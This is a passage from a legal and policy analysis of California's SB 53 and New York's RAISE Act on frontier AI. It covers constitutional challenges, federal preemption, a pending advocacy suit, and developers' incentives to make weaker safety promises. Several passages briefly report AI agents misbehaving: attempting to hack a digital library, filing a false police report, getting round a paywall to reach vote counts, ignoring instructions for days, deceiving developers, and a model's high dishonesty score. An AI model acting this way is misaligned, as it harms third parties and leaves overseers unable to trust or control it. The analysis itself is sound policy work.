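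SB 53 and the RAISE Act treat local and outside developers alike, and California's law falls heavily on California companies. New York's exemption for its own accredited colleges is harder to defend because it favours in-state institutions. But colleges hardly compete with OpenAI or Google to sell frontier models, and a court that objected to the exemption could extend or remove it without striking down the rest of the act.

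A developer could still argue under *Pike v. Bruce Church* (1970) that the laws' burden on commerce is clearly excessive compared with their local benefit. It would have to show that the burden of writing reports and publishing documents outweighs the public benefit of learning about risks that include mass deaths. The argument seems weak for companies with more than $500 million in revenue, especially since the two states accept largely the same documents.

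### Vagueness

A law violates due process if it is so unclear that ordinary people can't tell what it prohibits, or that officials can enforce it however they like. The undefined terms in both laws make vagueness an obvious argument for a developer to raise, but courts tolerate more vagueness when a law regulates businesses and imposes only civil penalties. In *Village of Hoffman Estates v. Flipside* (1982), the Supreme Court explained that businesses can be expected to study the rules and may be able to ask officials for clarification.

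A vagueness challenge to either law as a whole would probably fail, because many violations are clear. For example, a company that publishes no framework can't argue that it broke the law because the phrase "loss of control" is unclear.

A challenge to a particular penalty is more likely to succeed. In *FCC v. Fox Television Stations* (2012), the Supreme Court set aside action against broadcasters over brief swearing and nudity because the FCC had changed its policy after the broadcasts. Suppose Bonta sought a penalty in 2027 from a developer that hadn't reported an incident much like the Hugging Face attack. The developer could point out that a Cal OES official had publicly said that attack didn't need to be reported. Bonta might answer that Cal OES doesn't speak for him and that the official didn't have the later evidence about altered logs. A judge could still reasonably find that the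 developer had no fair warning.

New York could reduce this risk by defining the terms in a regulation before enforcing them. The developer would then have to challenge a specific rule, which is usually harder to call vague.

### Compelled speech

The strongest constitutional challenge to the two laws is probably under the First Amendment, which limits a state's power to compel speech as well as to restrict it. Both laws depend on making developers publish documents.

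In *NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018), the Supreme Court held that a California law probably violated the First Amendment. The law required licensed pregnancy centres, many of them opposed to abortion, to tell clients that the state offered free or low-cost services, including abortion. States have more freedom to require businesses to disclose "purely factual and uncontroversial information" about their own services, but this notice was about the state's services and a controversial subject.

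The law challenged in *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024) is more like the AI laws. It required large social media companies to report to California's attorney general how they defined and dealt with categories such as hate speech and disinformation. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, held that the law probably compelled companies to express opinions on controversial subjects. The state would therefore have had to show that the law was narrowly tailored to a compelling interest, and the court found that the state was unlikely to do so.

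A state defending the AI laws would argue that a developer chooses its own words and describes its own tests and security, which is closer to a food company listing ingredients than to a platform taking sides on hate speech. This argument is persuasive for incident reports, where the developer mostly gives a date and an account of what happened, and fairly persuasive for the parts of a framework that describe procedures.

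Risk assessments are harder to defend, because a prediction about whether a model could help kill more than 50 people is not purely factual. In *NetChoice v. Bonta* (2024), the Ninth Circuit upheld an injunction against a California requirement that online businesses assess the risk of exposing children to harmful material. A developer would argue that SB 53 similarly forces it to give opinions about danger. The developer could add that one listed risk, expert-level help with making weapons, concerns what a model tells its users.

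The state could answer that the children's law pushed companies to suppress lawful speech, while a developer can comply with the AI laws by honestly explaining its own risk assessment, whatever the conclusion. Preventing mass deaths is also about as compelling an interest as a state can have. These are good arguments, but a court that rejected them might strike down the duty to publish risk assessments and leave the incident reporting requirement in place.

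A pending case could show how the Ninth Circuit will treat AI transparency laws. xAI challenged AB 2013, a California law that requires developers to publish summaries of their training data. IAPP's *xAI v. Bonta* reports that a district judge refused to block the law and that xAI appealed, and suggests that the case could invalidate or weaken transparency laws across the country. That claim seems too broad for a decision about training data, but a ruling that AB 2013 compels speech would help a developer challenge SB 53.

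xAI also argues that AB 2013 takes its trade secrets without compensation, as LawAI (the Institute for Law & AI) explains. A developer would have more difficulty making that argument against SB 53 or the RAISE Act, since both let it redact trade secrets from the documents it publishes.

### Federal preemption

Federal law overrides conflicting state law, but an executive order alone does not. President Trump's Executive Order 14365 of December 2025 does not repeal or suspend any state statute. It directed the Justice Department to create a task force whose only job is to challenge state AI laws, and it made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for some federal broadband money. Mondaq's *Inside The DOJ's New AI Litigation Task Force* contrasts this with airline deregulation, where Congress barred states from regulating fares and routes. Without such a ban, the task force would have to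 persuade a court that a state law was invalid for some other reason.

The Justice Department task force's founding memo mentions interstate commerce and existing federal regulations, according to CBS News' *DOJ creates task force to challenge state AI regulations*. The first argument would have to overcome *Ross*, and the second needs a federal rule that conflicts with the states' requirements. CNA's *US Justice Department intervenes in xAI challenge to Colorado tech law* reports that the department claimed Colorado violated equal protection by allowing some discrimination meant to promote diversity. That argument would not apply to SB 53 or the RAISE Act, because neither regulates discrimination.

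In July, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) proposed a policy statement that treats a law like Colorado's as preempted where it conflicts with a federal regulatory scheme. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) quotes the privacy group EPIC's objection that the FTC has no authority to preempt state law. Even if it did, courts would give a policy statement little weight. In *Wyeth v. Levine* (2009), the Supreme Court refused to defer to the Food and Drug Administration's announcement that its labelling rules overrode state lawsuits.

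Congress could override both laws, and the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, would have come close to doing so. In *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), Rep. Jay Obernolte's office promised a uniform national standard to prevent "a patchwork of state regulations". Section 9(b) covers three areas: how developers disclose risks, how outsiders audit them and how they report incidents. In those areas, no state could create "new substantive obligations". Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reports that the office of the bill's co-author, Lori Trahan, said the bill would federalise the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois, although the word "new" might seem to spare laws already in force. The advocacy group ARI objected that the bill would override state laws immediately, while the federal system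 of outside assurance would take years to build.

Even that version would leave the states some powers. California's whistleblower rules might survive, since whistleblower protection is not among the three areas. The bill also preserves generally applicable law. According to Just Security, the White House's plan would likewise end reporting duties for frontier developers but keep ordinary negligence and product liability law. Bonta could therefore continue his suit against OpenAI, except for any part that depended on SB 53.

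In November, Trahan published a summary of a new version of the bill that switched to "floor preemption", which would override weaker state laws but leave more protective ones in force. The full text had still not been released on 29 November, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

A federal floor would create a new dispute over which law is more protective. If the federal deadline for reporting an incident were seven days, New York's 72-hour deadline would survive and California's 15-day deadline would not. But a law can be stricter in one respect and weaker in another. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* found that an earlier federal draft defined a critical safety incident more broadly than the states in some ways and more narrowly in others. If courts compared whole laws, a state could lose its strict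 deadline because of a narrow definition. If they compared individual provisions, developers might have to follow parts of several laws.

The bill is unlikely to displace either state law soon. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) shows no action since its referral to committee in July, and it will lapse when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats will then control both chambers, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. It also cites Politico's report that Trahan may proceed without Obernolte, her Republican co-author. But President Trump could veto a bill that preserved strict state laws, and Democrats alone would lack the two-thirds majority needed in each chamber to override him.

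### The advocacy groups' suit

Private plaintiffs could also affect how courts interpret SB 53. On 12 November 2026, Irreplaceable Education Fund, Public Citizen, Heat Initiative and the Alliance for Secure AI sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business in San Francisco Superior Court. Their lawyers include Matthew Platkin, a former attorney general of New Jersey. The plaintiffs want a judge to stop the companies from developing or deploying new models, according to Boston 25 News' *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*.

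The suit by Irreplaceable Education Fund and the other plaintiffs cites the attack on Hugging Face, as well as agents that tried to hack a university's digital library, sent a false report to the Philadelphia police and got around a paywall to reach Georgia's vote counts. It also quotes a stock market filing in which Anthropic warned that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident.

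The complaint's title and introduction mention only the Unfair Competition Law, and the press account does not mention SB 53. The plaintiffs might still cite SB 53 in support of their claim. They accuse the companies of endangering public health and interfering with the use of property. That language resembles California's definition of a nuisance, which suggests that nuisance law is at least one basis for the suit.

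A private plaintiff under the Unfair Competition Law must have lost money or property because of the defendant's conduct. The four groups say they had to divert resources from other work to deal with the dangers of AI. In *California Medical Association v. Aetna Health* (2023), the California Supreme Court accepted that kind of loss from a doctors' association whose staff had spent time responding to an insurer's policy. But a group can't count resources it spent only on preparing the lawsuit, so the companies will probably ask what each group would otherwise have done with the resources it diverted.

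If private plaintiffs tried to use SB 53 in this way, the companies would point to the clause that lets "only" the attorney general sue. The plaintiffs would answer that this clause concerns civil penalties, which they can't seek and don't need, because the Unfair Competition Law lets them ask for an injunction. In *Stop Youth Addiction v. Lucky Stores* (1998), the California Supreme Court allowed a private suit based on a criminal ban on selling cigarettes to minors, even though private parties couldn't enforce the ban directly. Voters later tightened the rules on who may sue, but plaintiffs can still base claims on laws they can't enforce directly. The plaintiffs seem to have the better argument, though a judge could decide that the legislature wanted only the attorney general to enforce SB 53.

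If the judge agreed with the plaintiffs, the court might have to define "loss of control" or "deceptive techniques" in a case where neither attorney general is a party. The plaintiffs would want a broad definition, perhaps broader than Bonta's. Bonta would have a chance to respond on appeal, because parties in Unfair Competition Law appeals must send him their briefs. A published appellate decision would bind California's trial courts in his later SB 53 cases.

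A judge could also dismiss the case without interpreting SB 53. An order to halt new models at five companies would go far beyond what either AI law requires, and the judge would have to connect it to specific unlawful conduct by each company.

An employee's lawsuit could lead more directly to an interpretation of SB 53. The law lets protected employees sue over retaliation, and a court hearing such a case might have to decide whether the employee had reasonable cause to believe that the company had broken the law. Its decision would show which readings the judge considered reasonable, though the court wouldn't have to settle the definition of every term.

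Private plaintiffs have fewer options in New York than in California. They can sue over deceptive business practices, but in *Schlessinger v. Valspar* (2013), the Court of Appeals refused to let customers use that right just to enforce another consumer statute that didn't let them sue. So a New Yorker would need to show that a developer's statement was deceptive in itself, which a judge could decide without interpreting the RAISE Act.

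## Whether developers adopt the stricter rule

A developer that would rather not fight either law can follow the stricter state rule everywhere, as companies in other industries have often done. Whether AI developers will do the same depends on the duty in question, because a developer writes some of the rules it must follow.

### The California and Brussels effects

The political scientist David Vogel described the "California effect" in *Trading Up* (1995). California set stricter limits on car exhaust than the rest of the United States, and carmakers met them because they needed the sales in California. In 1990, Congress raised the national standards to California's level. Vogel argued that companies already meeting a strict rule have a reason to support it elsewhere, since complying costs their competitors more. For example, German carmakers that exported to the United States backed tighter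 limits in Europe.

In *The Brussels Effect* (2012), the law professor Anu Bradford set out five conditions under which companies apply one government's rules worldwide. The government must have a large market, the capacity to enforce its rules and a willingness to make them strict. The rules must apply to something that can't easily move away, such as sales to local consumers. And it must be illegal, technically difficult or too expensive for companies to treat that market separately.

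Bradford also distinguished between companies changing their own conduct and other governments copying a law. New York's March 2026 amendments are an example of copying. Botero and Zweifel-Keegan, in *The new frontier*, call them a "remarkably rapid example of the Sacramento Effect". Companies also influenced legislatures. According to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, the state bills that became law were modest and mirrored industry practice, while the most demanding bills failed.

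### Can a developer treat the two states separately?

Frontier AI meets most of Bradford's conditions. About one in six Americans lives in California or New York, and a developer can't avoid New York's law by moving its staff or servers if it still sells there. Michael Borgia of Davis Wright Tremaine told Cybersecurity Law Report that New York's Department of Financial Services was among the country's "most ambitious and aggressive" technology regulators. But the department's AI office is new and can't sue for the main penalties itself. Each state's law is also stricter on some points, so a developer would have to combine the two to get the strictest version.

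Bradford's condition about separate treatment is the hardest to apply. A developer could block customers in New York, much as Meta said in 2024 that it would withhold some models from the European Union. The developer would lose a lot of business and gain little, because neither state tells developers how their models must behave. The same model can comply in both states if the developer files and publishes the right documents.

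Those documents are easier to divide. Neither law forbids a developer from publishing two frameworks, or one framework with a New York annex. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* already covers California and the European Union in one text but limits some promises to Europe, such as a plan to correct any failure to follow the framework. It also makes one OpenAI company responsible for complying with SB 53 and another responsible in Europe.

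A New York annex would save a developer little money. A developer that broke a promise made only in the annex might avoid California's penalty of up to $1 million, but it could still owe New York up to $3 million for a later violation. Bonta could also argue that the annex is part of the framework SB 53 requires the developer to follow. And the developer can't easily limit its testing to New York, because customers elsewhere use the same model.

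### Duties where the stricter rule costs little

New York's 72-hour deadline is the rule that developers are most likely to follow in both states. The law firm Kilpatrick's *From Transparency to Oversight* predicts that companies may design their incident procedures around it. The deadline could be hard to meet. Marian Waldmann Agarwal, a partner at Morrison Foerster, told Cybersecurity Law Report that companies usually face "lots of chaos" while they work out what went wrong. But a developer has to do that work for New York anyway, and sending the same report to California adds almost no work.

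The shared definition of a critical safety incident gives the developer another reason to report to both states. Its New York report must explain why the event qualifies as such an incident. If the developer told Cal OES that the same event did not qualify, Bonta could quote the New York report against it. The developer could say it had filed in New York only as a precaution, but sending the precautionary report to both states would be safer.

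The developer would be unwise to write New York's 72-hour deadline into its framework. If it then reported an incident to California on the fourth day, it would meet SB 53's 15-day deadline but still violate SB 53 by breaking its own promise. OpenAI promises only to report "within the required deadlines", and xAI (2026), the developer of the Grok models, uses the same phrase. Both can work to New York's deadline without making it enforceable in California.

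A developer can also easily align its summaries of risk from internal use by sending both states the same summary within 30 days of the end of each quarter. It can run one whistleblowing channel for all its staff. Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* describes plans for a channel open to employees generally, in wording that closely follows SB 53's, including the reference to a "specific and substantial danger". Developers won't extend registration to California, because the state has no office to receive the form.

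### Why a developer may promise less

The duty to follow a framework can lead a developer to promise less, although stricter rules usually make companies do more. The developer decides what to promise, and both states can penalise it for breaking a promise. Promising less therefore reduces its risk of penalties, as long as the framework still covers the ten matters the laws list.

Suppose a developer releases four models a year and its framework makes ten promises about each release, so it could break a promise 40 times a year. A detailed framework might promise that two outside teams will test each model for three weeks, while a general one might promise outside testing "where appropriate". The table assumes the developer is ten times as likely to break a detailed promise as a general one, and that New York has an even chance of penalising the general framework for lacking detail. It also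 assumes that breaches are independent, that both states discover every breach and that judges always impose the maximum penalty.

| | Detailed framework | General framework |
|---|---|---|
| Promises in a year | 40 | 40 |
| Chance of breaking each one | 5% | 0.5% |
| Expected breaches | 2 | 0.2 |
| Chance of at least one breach | 87% | 18% |
| Chance of a New York penalty for lack of detail | 0% | 50% |
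| Expected penalties in both states | $6.3 million | $1.1 million |

The combined maximum penalty for n breaches is (4n − 2) million dollars, or nothing if there are none. The expected penalty in millions is therefore four times the expected number of breaches, minus twice the chance of at least one. That is 4 × 2 − 2 × 0.87, or about $6.3 million, for the detailed framework, and 4 × 0.2 − 2 × 0.18, or about $0.4 million, for the general framework. The possible New York penalty for the general framework document itself raises its total to about $1.1 million.

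The general framework is $5.2 million cheaper, but only because the developer breaks one in 20 of its detailed promises. If it broke fewer than about one in 85, the detailed framework would be cheaper. The laws therefore discourage ambitious promises more than detailed ones, and they give a developer good reason to promise only what its staff already do reliably.

A New York court would probably count one document as one violation. If it instead counted each of the ten matters the document describes too vaguely as a separate violation, the maximum penalty for the document would rise from $1 million to $28 million, and the general framework would become the more expensive choice.

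For a company with annual revenue of $20 billion, or about $385 million a week, a delayed release could easily cost more than these penalties. If a promised test delayed a model by a week and cost the company just over 1 percent of that week's sales, the loss would match the $4 million combined maximum penalty for a later violation. Its managers might be tempted to skip the test and pay the penalty, but they would find it easier not to have promised the test.

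### What five developers have published

The frameworks of the five largest American developers give this theory mixed support. The table covers the versions issued or announced between December 2025 and June 2026, which the developers may revise before the RAISE Act takes effect.

| Developer | State laws named | Use of one text | Change in specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | SB 53 | One text for California and Europe, plus a separate safety policy | New document in May 2026 |
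| Anthropic | SB 53 | One text for all legal requirements, plus a voluntary policy | Voluntary policy dropped its promise to pause |
| Google | SB 53 only through a footnote link, in the sections on scope and risk management | One framework covering severe risks generally | More capability levels, but perhaps fewer repeat evaluations |
| Meta | Neither, in the sections on governance and reporting | One framework covering catastrophic risks generally | More specific |
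| xAI | Neither, though its previous version named SB 53 | One text based largely on the European code | Fewer numbers, more procedures |

OpenAI and xAI do not mention the RAISE Act in their frameworks, even though both published them after Hochul signed the amended version. The omission does not violate the act, which regulates what a framework describes, not which laws it cites. But it suggests that neither company wrote its framework mainly for New York. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* advises companies to check whether they can reuse their existing documents in New York.

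European rules seem to have had more influence. OpenAI and xAI both describe loss of control as people losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. That wording follows the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which companies can use to show they comply with the EU's AI Act. Neither state's law defines "loss of control", so an attorney general could quote a company's definition against it. An agent that ignored instructions for several days would arguably meet that definition, even if engineers could have shut it down once they noticed.

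#### Separating legal promises from voluntary ones

Anthropic provides the clearest support for the idea that developers promise less when their promises are enforceable. It has followed a voluntary Responsible Scaling Policy since 2023. Shortly before SB 53 took effect, it published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework. It said the new document would be used for "SB 53 and other regulatory requirements", while the older policy would remain voluntary and could go further than the law.

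Gallagher, in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, calls the compliance framework "significantly thinner" and says that Anthropic defined levels of risk without committing to particular safeguards at each level. She writes for the Midas Project, the watchdog group that accused OpenAI of breaking its framework. Anthropic also weakened the voluntary policy in February 2026, when it dropped its promise to pause development if it couldn't meet its own safety thresholds. Legal penalties can't fully explain that change, because Anthropic had already put its legal commitments in another document. Its chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, blamed competition from companies that were "blazing ahead".

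OpenAI made a similar division in May. It described its Frontier Governance Framework as focused on specific legal obligations and kept its Preparedness Framework for practices that go beyond them (OpenAI, 2026). In the governance framework, OpenAI makes some firm commitments, such as not deploying a model whose remaining risk exceeds acceptable levels, but it says only that it "may" seek input from outside experts.

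Dividing promises this way may protect a developer less than it hopes. OpenAI states in its governance framework that the two documents "together describe OpenAI's practices". California's attorney general could use that sentence to argue that SB 53 covers promises in both, and could also treat a broken voluntary promise as a deceptive statement under the state's general consumer law.

#### Numbers that disappeared and promises that grew

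xAI removed its most easily checked promises. In its framework of 30 December 2025, xAI (2025) set two numerical limits for releasing a model. The model had to answer fewer than one in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry, and it had to be dishonest less than half the time on MASK, a test that compares a model's neutral answers with those it gives under pressure to lie. The company also named four tests of dangerous knowledge and skills.

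xAI's framework of 30 June 2026 contains none of these limits or named tests. It instead promises procedures, including a full risk assessment at least once a year and evaluations before every public release. A state could enforce these new commitments, but an outsider could have checked whether xAI met the old limit by running MASK, without access to the company's records.

xAI had already had trouble with that limit. In August 2025, it released Grok Code Fast 1, which was dishonest 71.9 percent of the time, a week after publishing a framework with the same 50 percent maximum. According to *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, the company argued that the result didn't matter much for a coding model. SB 53 was not yet in force. If xAI had done the same in February 2026, Bonta could have sued it for breaking its framework by comparing two published numbers.

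The June text gives no reason for removing the limits. SB 53 requires a developer to publish a justification for any material modification, so xAI may have violated the law unless it published one elsewhere or kept the December text in force for California. xAI could have removed the limits for reasons unrelated to liability, such as replacing outdated tests or following the European code more closely.

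Meta moved in the opposite direction. In April 2026, Meta's *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* announced a "more rigorous" framework, and the document supports that description. For each frontier model it releases, closed or open, Meta promised a report on how it tested the model, how long the tests took, how much access outside evaluators had and what undesirable behaviour training had encouraged. It also promised to publish a description of how each model should behave and to test whether the model follows it. Many of the promises include qualifiers such as "as appropriate", but a company trying only to minimise its legal exposure would not have made so many promises.

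Google's changes are harder to classify. In April, Google added a second set of capability levels to its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) to cover significant risks that arise before a model reaches the critical levels. The newsletter article *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* describes the new version as an improvement, partly because it also raised the security standard for models that criminals could misuse.

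But Google may have narrowed its promise to evaluate updated models. According to Gallagher, the company had promised new evaluations whenever an update brought "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance". In February 2026, it updated the Deep Think mode of its Gemini 3 model, which then scored 84.6 percent on a reasoning test where Gemini 3 Pro had scored 31.1 percent. Google said its existing evaluations applied and that it had done additional ones. Under the April text, Google must reassess an updated model only if it also believes the improvement could undermine its earlier conclusion that the risk was acceptable. If Gallagher described the old promise completely, Google now has more discretion to skip another assessment.

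Developers also have reasons to promise more. In July, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) raised Meta from sixth to fourth place and lowered xAI from fourth to seventh, with a failing grade. The institute campaigns for stricter AI safety, and its index grades much more than frameworks, so the frameworks may not have caused either change. A developer that wants business customers or better relations with regulators may care more about a good grade than about a penalty of a few million dollars.

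### What happened with data-breach notices

Companies have faced a similar choice since 2003, when California began requiring them to notify people whose personal data had been stolen. Every state now has such a law, but the deadlines differ. Florida generally allows 30 days and Texas allows 60.

At first, some companies followed the strict rule only where they had to. In 2005, the data broker ChoicePoint notified about 35,000 Californians that criminals had obtained their records. No other state then required such notice. After public anger and pressure from attorneys general in other states, the company notified about 110,000 more people elsewhere.

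*Do Data Breach Disclosure Laws Reduce Identity Theft?* (Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti, 2011) compared states that adopted these laws at different times and estimated that the laws reduced identity theft from breaches by 6.1 percent on average. If every company had applied California's rule nationwide from the start, the later laws should have made little difference. The study therefore suggests that many companies did not, although some of the organisations that lost data were local and had few customers in California.

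A company with customers in several states can meet every breach-notification deadline by working to the shortest. Companies write a separate letter for Massachusetts, because California requires a description of what happened while Massachusetts forbids describing the nature of the breach. Agarwal usually approaches state laws in a similar way. She told Cybersecurity Law Report that her firm tries to build a common baseline covering about 90 percent of a company's duties and then adds what particular states require.

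AI developers will probably be more willing than breached companies were to follow a single deadline in every state. A company that loses personal data can sort the victims by address, but when an AI agent deceives its developer, there is no list of affected residents. More worryingly, both kinds of company can avoid every deadline by deciding that they have nothing to report. In a 2016 study of 445 breach notices, Fabio Bisogni suggested that companies might not be reporting some breaches. A short deadline could make an AI developer more tempted to decide that an incident isn't reportable, particularly when the definition depends on whether a model was deceptive.

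### Illinois's annual audits

Illinois enacted SB 315 in July 2026, which requires annual independent audits starting in 2028. Neither California nor New York requires an audit, so Illinois will have the strictest audit rule of the three. A developer can't easily limit an audit to Illinois, because the auditor will examine the same staff, tests and models that serve the rest of the country. California and New York could then subpoena the results.

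Audits would make it harder for a developer to break a promise unnoticed. The example above assumed that the states discover every breach. If they discovered only one in ten without audits, the expected penalty for the detailed framework would be about $0.4 million. An auditor who found every breach would raise it to $6.3 million. A developer could respond by keeping its promises more reliably or by making them vaguer before 2028. Gallagher expects audits to achieve little without minimum standards, because a company can write a framework that makes its audit easy to pass.

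At least one developer seems willing to accept the Illinois law, SB 315. In a policy blueprint, OpenAI listed it with SB 53 and the RAISE Act as "harmonized approaches" that a federal law should build on. Like the carmakers in Vogel's account, OpenAI will already have to meet the state rules and would benefit if its competitors did too. A federal law could replace the state ones, so OpenAI may be supporting them partly to get a single national rule.

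### When a developer would sue instead

Suing makes financial sense for a developer only if the expected savings exceed the cost of the lawsuit. If a constitutional challenge cost $5 million and had a one-in-four chance of success, winning would have to save the developer more than $20 million over the years that the duty would otherwise apply. The developer would also have to keep complying during the case unless a judge suspended the law.

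The reporting deadlines, internal-use summaries, registration and whistleblowing channels should all add far less than that to what a large developer already spends. The developer will likely follow the stricter rule where both states impose one of these duties, and comply with the only rule where just one state does. It would probably also accept New York's demand for a detailed framework, as long as it could describe existing practices and redact sensitive passages.

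A developer would have more reason to sue if a state ordered it to publish a security weakness, or if an audit requirement delayed its releases. For the company with $20 billion in revenue, a delay that cost about 5 percent of one week's sales would reach the $20 million threshold. The maximum penalties under the two AI laws would reach it only after six violations in each state, when they would total $22 million.

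A developer would rarely need to sue over a burdensome promise in its own framework, because it can publish a revised version with its reasons. For example, a developer that found three weeks of outside testing too slow could promise one week instead, and neither attorney general could penalise it for the change alone, as long as the framework still met the legal requirements.
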